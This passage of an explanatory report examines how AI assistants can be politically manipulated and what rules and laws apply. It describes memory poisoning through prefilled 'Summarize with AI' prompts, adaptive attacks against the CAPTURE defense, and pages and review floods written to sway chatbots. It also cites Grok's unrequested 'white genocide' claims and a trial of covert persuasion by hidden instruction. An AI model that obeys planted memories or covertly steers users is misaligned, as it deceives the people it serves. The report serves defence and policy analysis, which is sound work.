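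The memory's wording mattered much more. When the memory began with "rumor has it," only one of the five models still granted access. But two memory products Kwon tested always rewrote tentative remarks as plain facts before storing them. The models he checked made the right decision when they could also consult a reliable staff directory. An assistant has no such directory for its user's political opinions, though it can ask the user.

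Source labels also fail when planted text appears to come from the user. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) studies what an assistant should do when new information contradicts its memory. If the assistant remembers that the user supports rent control and a later message says they oppose it, the user may have changed their mind, but they may also be joking or have pasted a paragraph from someone else's website.

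The researchers prove a limit on any rule that considers only a claim's source and the time since the old belief was last confirmed:

share of planted claims accepted + share of real changes rejected ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ measures how well source and timing can distinguish planted claims from real changes when the attacker imitates real changes as closely as possible. It ranges from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If δ is 0, an assistant that rejects 20 percent of real changes must accept at least 80 percent of planted claims. For a "Summarize with AI" button, δ is close to 0 if the assistant treats the prefilled prompt as the user's own words.

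CAPTURE, the system they built, therefore also uses the user's conversation history. It can keep the old memory, revise it, add a new one or limit the new claim to one context. If the right choice is unclear, it can prompt the user or set the claim aside. A claim that is set aside doesn't affect answers and expires after about two weeks unless something confirms it. The table shows results, in percent, for CAPTURE and two simpler rules on 480 simulated histories.

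| Rule | Planted claims that affected an answer | Real changes that the assistant adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer recent information | 51.6 | 85.7 |
| Accept only what comes from the user | 20.0 | 74.1 |
| CAPTURE | 11.5 | 83.5 |

The largest difference was for planted text that users had pasted into the conversation. It succeeded 43.6 percent of the time against the rule that trusts the user's messages and 17.5 percent against CAPTURE. But when attackers adapted their wording to each system, their overall success rose to 24.7 percent against CAPTURE and 22.1 percent against the simpler rule, a difference that could be due to chance. CAPTURE's remaining advantage was that it adopted more real changes.

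Hossain and colleagues also tested CAPTURE on the conversation histories of 40 real people, but the researchers wrote the attacks themselves. Its most promising feature for protecting political memories is probably that it can ask the user. A planted claim can imitate the wording and timing of a real change of mind, but the user knows whether they have changed their mind about, for example, rent control. CAPTURE asked such questions in about 8 percent of interactions, which some people might find annoying.

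### Websites that share an operator

Site networks leave public traces, but most of these have innocent explanations. Investigators often start with hosting. Sites that share a server, similar registration details or an advertising account may have the same owner. A shared server is weak evidence because large hosting companies put thousands of unrelated customers on one machine. A shared advertising account is stronger evidence because the sites' ad revenue goes to the account's owner.

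Investigators can trace how copied text moves between sites by comparing publication times and archived copies to find the earliest version. Newspapers legitimately republish the same news agency reports, so identical articles prove little. An unusual translation mistake repeated on ten sites is better evidence of a common source, though the sites could have copied it from one another without any agreement.

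Investigators can also map which sites cite which. In a circular citation, one site cites a second, which cites a third, which cites the first, and none leads to a document or witness outside the circle. An assistant that counts pages could mistake this for agreement among three independent sources. The Russian outlet in the Demos study posed a similar risk.

Crawler settings are much less informative, as the dispute over the Demos study showed. Site owners use a robots.txt file to tell automated visitors which pages they may read. Fox's *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers* (2026) explains that most tools that open a page at a user's request ignore this file, and that some sites block AI crawlers without knowing it. The same unusual rules on several sites, or a change to the rules on all of them on the same day, would be more informative.

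Several weak clues together can make a strong case, but only if the investigator allows for coincidence. Suppose one in 100 unrelated sites shares a suspicious site's hosting company, and one in 200 carries some of the same articles. If the two clues are independent, one unrelated site in 20,000 will match on both, so an investigator who checks 100,000 sites should still expect five false matches. The clues may not be independent, since a small web design firm might give all its clients the same host and news feed.

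Evidence that one operator runs several sites doesn't show who the operator is or who pays for the work. Registration and payment records can identify a company or person, but investigators usually need a contract, internal documents or testimony to show that a government or campaign ordered the work. A contractor may use the same sites for several clients. The Talarico video fits Storm-1516's earlier work, but resemblance alone can't rule out an imitator.

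A provider can act before settling these questions. If ten linked sites carry the same article, an assistant can treat them as one source, whoever owns them. The same rule would rightly apply to honest newspapers that republish an agency report, because the copies add no independent evidence. A propagandist could have a language model reword each copy, but the assistant could still check whether any of the ten sites had a source of its own.

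## Company rules and law

Identifying who planted a memory or runs a network of websites doesn't show whether that person broke a rule. Neither the European Union nor the US Congress has passed a law specifically about political messages that reach voters through an assistant's answers. The closest laws cover advertisers, social media platforms, foreign agents and dishonest businesses. Companies' own rules mostly govern what people do with their products.

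| Channel | Company rules | EU law | US law | What is uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted memory | Filters and account bans | Data protection law lets users correct false entries | Law on deceptive business practices, for sellers | Campaigns in the US, and entries the user never notices |
| Page written for assistants | Google's spam policies | Labels on political advertising | "Paid for by" notices in federal races, registration of foreign agents | Answers that repeat the page without its label |
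| Ranked feed | Bans on fake accounts and engagement | Risk, transparency and data-access duties for the largest platforms | Very little | Ranking choices that affect US users |
| Provider's own steering | Voluntary pledges | Ban on manipulation that causes significant harm | Law on deceptive business practices, within First Amendment limits | Small, hidden shifts in opinion |

### Ads below the answer

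Campaigns can't buy labeled ads in ChatGPT, which began showing ads to adults on its Free and Go plans in the United States on February 9, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the ads appear below an answer and don't influence it. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (updated November 20, 2026) bar advertisers from arguing for or against a candidate, party, referendum or public policy. Government bodies can't advertise at all, even to publicize a service. OpenAI also keeps ordinary ads out of conversations about political advocacy or campaigning, although a passing reference to politics doesn't necessarily exclude them.

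OpenAI's ban on political ads is voluntary, and the company describes them only as "currently" disallowed. When it announced its ad test, it said it would "expand responsibly as safeguards mature." If OpenAI ever accepted political ads, ChatGPT's memory would become valuable to campaigns, because ChatGPT may already use memories and past chats to choose ads for people who have personalization turned on. Advertisers never see the memories, but ChatGPT could still use a stored complaint about rent to decide who sees an ad about housing. EU law would prevent some of this, since it forbids targeting political ads by profiling people on their political opinions.

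OpenAI's ban on political ads currently keeps campaigns out of the only place where voters could easily recognize an ad, but it doesn't stop them from trying to influence the assistant's answers.

### Planted memories

A business that hides an instruction in a "Summarize with AI" button may already be breaking US law. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the ban. According to the law firm Reed Smith, deception means a material statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and affect a decision about a product or service. A button labeled as a way to get a summary seems to meet this test if it also sends the assistant an undisclosed instruction to trust the seller.

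A campaign's button fits much less well, because a vote isn't a decision about a product or service. The FTC might be able to pursue a company that sells the buttons, or a partisan news site that sells subscriptions. Prosecutors could try computer-crime law, which bans unauthorized access, but it is unclear whether a court would consider the access unauthorized when the user clicked the link while logged in to their own account.

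EU data protection law gives users more options. A stored sentence claiming that someone supports a flat tax is personal data about a political opinion, which the law protects more strictly than most data. The user can have a false entry corrected or deleted, and can ask the provider for any information it has about where the entry came from. But users can use these rights only if they notice the entry, and an instruction to trust a particular news site may not count as a fact about the user.

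Account bans are a weak deterrent against campaigns that use links to plant memories in a voter's AI assistant. Such a campaign doesn't need an account with the provider, because the prompt runs in the voter's account. The provider therefore has to rely on technical defenses.

### Pages written for assistants

Google has the most detailed company rules on manipulating AI answers. Its definition of spam now includes attempts to do this in Search, and Google may lower an offending site's rank or remove the site from results. PPC Land (2026) reports that this wording dates from May 15 and clarified existing rules without adding new ones.

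Several parts of Visigent's proposal for the Massachusetts governor's race could break these rules:

- **Hundreds of policy pages.** Google prohibits "scaled content abuse," which means generating many pages mainly to influence rankings and not to help readers.
- **Paid placements on reputable sites.** Google may penalize third-party material that a site hosts mainly because the site already ranks well.
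- **Paid articles with links.** Google treats these as spam if the links improve the campaign site's ranking, unless a tag in the code cancels the benefit.

In the first two cases, Google has to judge the purpose of the material. It allows paid articles meant for a publication's own readers, and a campaign can always say it was writing for voters. Visigent's promise to change what chatbots say would make that claim harder to defend, but only if Google knew about it.

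The rule on borrowed reputation is also weaker in Europe. Google can penalize the placed page elsewhere, but in the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighboring countries) it can only rank the page separately from the site that hosts it. The page then loses the borrowed reputation but can still appear in search results on its own merits.

Google's list of spam practices doesn't include simply making a false claim on one's own website. A page like Thomas Germain's, which called him a champion hot dog eater, could therefore comply, although Google reserves the right to act against spam it hasn't listed. The policy covers only Search. It doesn't mention the separate Gemini app, and it can't bind OpenAI or Anthropic.

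OpenAI's rules restrict what campaigns produce with ChatGPT but not which sources ChatGPT uses. *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibits using OpenAI's services to create campaign messages at scale, run a public campaign chatbot or write fake comments. A campaign may use ChatGPT to summarize polls or help draft a speech that a person will deliver. A campaign that used ChatGPT to write hundreds of policy pages would probably break the rules, but it could write them with another company's model, and ChatGPT could still cite them. It could use Claude, for example, because Anthropic treats requests for campaign content as legitimate as long as the campaign isn't deceptive.

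The law mostly relies on labels. Since October 10, 2025, an EU regulation has required political ads to identify themselves as such and name their sponsor. Its definition of a political ad covers even a paid article on someone else's website. But the duties fall on sponsors, advertising firms and publishers, and an assistant that repeats the article without being paid is probably none of these. Google and Meta responded to the regulation by ending political advertising in the EU, which may make unlabeled methods more attractive.

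In the United States, federal rules require a "paid for by" notice on political committees' public websites and on messages they pay to place on other people's sites. Campaigns in state contests, such as the Massachusetts governor's race, have to follow state law instead. Openly partisan pages are otherwise legal. One example is the searchable research on Republican candidates that NOTUS described, which American Bridge produced and publishes on its own site. The First Amendment usually protects even false political statements unless they are defamatory or fraudulent.

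The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do political or public relations work in the United States for a foreign government to register, disclose their contracts and label their material. But an assistant can repeat a claim from a site Clock Tower X runs for Israel without the label. In February 2025, then-Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to limit criminal charges under the act to conduct resembling traditional espionage. An operation run from Russia, such as Storm-1516, has little reason to register.

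The Cipher Brief describes a Chinese state television investigation of generative engine optimization (GEO) in which researchers used a tool called Liqing to flood the web with reviews of Apollo-9, a fitness tracker that didn't exist. Chatbots began recommending it within hours, and some still did so a day after the fraud became public. Three-month subscriptions to such tools cost from about $520 to $4,765 on Chinese shopping sites. As of December 2026, China does not seem to have adopted a regulation aimed at GEO. Its 2023 rules on generative AI do require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values," so Chinese law is clearer about what assistants may say on politics than about who may try to influence them.

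### What the midterm safeguards protected

The safeguards companies announced for the 2026 midterms were strongest on voting procedures. *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) describes how Google supplied its AI products with information on polling places and deadlines from state and local governments and from Democracy Works. Google also verifies election advertisers and prohibits content that misleads people about how, when or where to vote. Claude shows a banner that directs users with voting questions to TurboVote, a Democracy Works service.

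Anthropic also tested whether people could misuse Claude. It gave its models 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, and Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them. In longer simulations of influence operations, Opus responded appropriately 94 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 90 percent. These tests measure how easily Claude helps someone produce propaganda, but not how it responds when a search returns propaganda. In another test, the two models searched the web in response to more than 90 percent of questions about the midterms. Searching keeps their answers up to date but also exposes the models to pages written for AI assistants to read.

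The false accusation against James Talarico got past these safeguards because it didn't concern voting procedures, and the people asking about it weren't trying to misuse the chatbots. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, Microsoft had acknowledged in September that election information can be "incomplete, contested, or stripped of essential context." Jessica Brandt, who wrote the article, recommends that chatbots warn users about data voids, as many search engines do. A company could give this warning without deciding whether the accusation was true.

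Members of both parties in Congress pressed the companies to do more, using letters that could embarrass a company but not compel it to act. Bernard (2026) reports that Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, sent them a list of recommended measures in March. In May, the office of Mike Lawler, a Republican representative from New York, released a joint letter warning AI companies that a small bias repeated to tens of millions of users could influence voters more than any newspaper (Rep. Lawler's office, 2026). In July, it released another letter asking four federal agencies to protect the midterms from AI risks (Rep. Lawler's office, 2026). *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that senior Democrats were still asking for stronger safeguards two weeks before the vote.

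### Ranked feeds

The EU regulates feeds much more closely than assistants. Under its Digital Services Act (DSA), platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks they create for elections. They must also explain their main ranking criteria and offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling the user. Fines can reach 6 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

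A platform that secretly multiplied one candidate's ranking scores, as in the earlier example, would have trouble reconciling the multiplier with an honest account of its ranking criteria. A lower reply weight that helped the same candidate would be harder to challenge, because the DSA doesn't prescribe particular weights.

Outsiders need data to detect either change. Since October 2025, vetted researchers have been able to apply for platforms' internal data to study risks in the EU. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

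The Commission's investigation of TikTok over the Romanian campaign was still open after 22 months, and Romania had held a new election in the meantime. A fine could encourage platforms to take better precautions, but this process is too slow to protect the election that prompts it. The EU's political advertising rules, which took effect a year after the Romanian campaign, would now require clear labels on influencers' paid posts.

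US law leaves most ranking choices to the platforms. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that the First Amendment protects a platform when it selects and arranges posts according to its own standards. The Court left open whether this protection covers an algorithm that responds only to users' behavior. X presents its feed as a model's prediction of what each user wants, and stressing that no one at the company picks the posts may make it harder for X to claim that the ranking is its own speech.

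The DSA can also apply to assistants, especially those built into a large service, such as Google's AI Overviews in Google Search and Grok in X. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into Grok's use on X and extended an older one to cover X's switch to a Grok-based ranking system. ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold for the DSA's strictest duties, and the Commission began assessing whether to apply them. The law is harder to apply to answers that come only from a model's training, because it covers services that transmit, store or search other people's content.

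### Steering by the provider, and Europe's harm threshold

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to banning political manipulation by an assistant. It has applied since February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A violation has several elements, and the eight-week trial of covert persuasion shows how hard they would be to prove. Suppose that a provider gave its assistant the same kind of hidden instruction, but in favor of a candidate:

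1. **The technique must be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive.** A secret instruction to slip arguments into other conversations probably qualifies.
2. **It must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision.** This is doubtful if the assistant adds one or two accurate sentences.
3. **It must lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made.** The trial found a shift of about 1 percentage point, but even the researchers couldn't identify which individuals had changed their minds.
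4. **It must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.** The act's introductory text emphasizes health and financial interests, and a changed vote isn't obviously either of these.

A regulator could argue that manipulating an election harms voters as a group, but the provider could respond that people routinely vote for candidates they were persuaded to support. The ban is better suited to an assistant that tricks people out of their savings than to one that slightly influences many voters. It applies to people who supply or use an AI system, so it probably doesn't cover a campaign that only publishes a web page.

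The AI Act also classifies systems intended to influence how people vote as "high-risk". This would cover a chatbot that a campaign builds to win over voters. A general assistant with a secret political instruction is harder to classify, because its provider sells it for other purposes. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the duties for these high-risk systems to as late as December 2027.

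### The FTC's proposal on hidden steering

The United States has no comparable ban, but the FTC wants to apply existing law on deception. In July 2026 it published a draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) and took comments until July 31. It appears not to have issued a final version by early December. The FTC (2026) argues in its announcement that AI companies lead consumers to expect objective and accurate answers, so a company that distorts its answers for an undisclosed ideological purpose may be deceiving its customers.

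The FTC's earlier AI cases largely concerned false claims about a product's abilities, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy, whereas the new theory concerns what a product is secretly designed to do. The company's motive wouldn't matter, according to the law firm Steptoe, and the motives listed in the draft include advancing a developer's own policy preferences. That description fits Grok's unrequested claims about "white genocide" in May 2025 quite well, at least if someone at xAI with the authority to do so had ordered them.

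A company could avoid the problem by telling users about the steering. According to the law firm BCLP, a clear and conspicuous disclaimer could change what consumers reasonably expect. A provider might therefore protect itself with a general notice that its assistant reflects the company's values, but this wouldn't help a user recognize a particular slanted answer. BCLP also calls a policy statement the least binding of the FTC's tools.

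### When neutrality rules become political pressure

Under the draft, some attempts to reduce bias could also count as deception. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports that companies could violate Section 5 by training chatbots to avoid responses that discriminate against particular groups. An official who dislikes a chatbot's answers could apply such a broad standard selectively. Critics have two earlier cases in mind.

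In July 2025, President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government." It bars federal agencies from buying language models that fail a test of "ideological neutrality." The same month, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded internal documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta on how they suppress or downrank information. According to Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, Bailey complained that their chatbots had put Trump last when asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism, and he called the answers potentially deceptive under consumer law.

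Two law professors told Platformer that the companies would have a strong defense. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials can't use their regulatory powers to coerce private companies into punishing speech the government dislikes. Genevieve Lakier of the University of Chicago said the ruling applies to consumer protection powers too. Evelyn Douek of Stanford was less confident about the practical result, because a company may prefer to appease officials even when it would win in court.

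The order on federal purchases is on firmer legal ground than Missouri's demand. Its defenders can argue that the government may choose what it buys as a customer, and that the order doesn't regulate the versions sold to the public. Vendors can also meet part of the test by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. But according to an opinion article in The New Republic, the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, warned that companies would do more than a vague standard requires rather than risk violating it. A company that sells the same model to agencies and the public may not want to maintain separate political settings for each.

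Supporters of neutrality rules also have evidence for their concern. The New Republic cites a study by Stanford and Dartmouth researchers in which more than 10,000 Americans rated chatbots' political answers. The raters, including Democrats, saw nearly every major model as leaning left. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) makes a broader case for oversight, arguing that the integrity of AI systems is a consumer protection issue because people rely on them for so much of their information.

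However, a perceived slant doesn't prove that a company ordered it. In the same study, xAI's models were rated the second most left-leaning among those of eight companies, even though Elon Musk had publicly tried to move Grok to the right. The New Republic notes that the FTC's draft mentions xAI only once, as an example of how companies advertise accuracy, and doesn't discuss the changes to Grok's instructions. If the FTC applied its theory first to companies the administration dislikes and ignored the best-documented case, the critics would have a strong argument.

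Comments from groups with different politics challenged the draft on free speech grounds. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argues that every model reflects design choices, so there is no "unaltered" version that the FTC could tell a company to restore. It says the proposal restricts speech by viewpoint, and that letting companies comply by adding disclaimers only adds compelled speech. In EFF's own summary, *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) say the government can't make itself the arbiter of truth. ICLE, a law-and-economics research center, also argues that the First Amendment protects AI companies' editorial judgment. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares the draft with the FTC's 1978 attempt to limit television ads for sugary foods aimed at children, after which Congress reduced the agency's powers.

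EFF's point about baselines is convincing against a rule that requires neutral answers, since someone has to define neutrality, but it is weaker against a rule about specific hidden instructions. Investigators can determine whether a company told its assistant not to name its owner as a source of misinformation without deciding which answer would have been balanced. A narrow rule against undisclosed instructions to favor or protect a candidate, party or owner would cover the clearest abuses and give officials less room to punish answers they dislike.

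### How the main reform proposals would work

Reformers mostly propose disclosing who paid for a message, recording where an assistant's memories come from, and letting independent researchers audit the systems. Each of these would work better for some channels than for others.

| Proposal | Planted memory | Page written for assistants | Ranked feed | Provider's steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose paid influence | Weak, since the instruction is meant to stay hidden | Useful if the assistant repeats the label | Useful for paid influencers, weak for fake accounts | Possible for system prompts, difficult for training |
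| Record the source of each memory | Strong | Only if the page plants a memory | Only if an agent stores what it reads | None |
| Independent audits | Weak if few users have the memory | Can show whether a page changes answers | Strong with internal data | Strong if the change affects everyone |

Disclosure has the firmest legal basis in the United States, where the Supreme Court upheld disclaimers on political ads in *Citizens United* (2010). The practical problem is getting the label from a web page into an assistant's answer. Google already recognizes a code that marks a link as sponsored. Campaigns could add a similar tag naming the sponsor to political pages and paid articles, and assistants could then write "according to material paid for by" the campaign. Providers could adopt this voluntarily. A law requiring them to repeat the label would be easier to challenge, because it would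 dictate part of the answer.

None of this would stop operations that lie about who they are. OpenAI supports the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a US Senate bill against knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates. The bill might cover a video like the one about Talarico, but it would be very hard to enforce against people in Russia. It would not cover a false page written by a person, although an assistant could repeat that page as easily as one written by AI.

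Recording the source of each memory would help with only one channel, but it would take few resources and wouldn't require anyone to judge political content. It would also make an existing right in the EU more useful. Users there can ask where their personal data came from, but a provider can't tell them if it never recorded the source.

Audits help most when the provider itself is the suspected manipulator, because it can make false promises about its own conduct. Yet Google's spam policy prohibits automated searches without permission, including those by researchers collecting AI answers as well as marketers checking their rankings. The Cipher Brief argues that audit access should be mandatory because companies have no commercial incentive to look for manipulation on obscure subjects. Lawmakers could begin by exempting qualified researchers from such bans if they publish their methods and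 protect users' data. This exemption would not dictate what a company's assistant says, so it should face fewer First Amendment objections than a neutrality rule.
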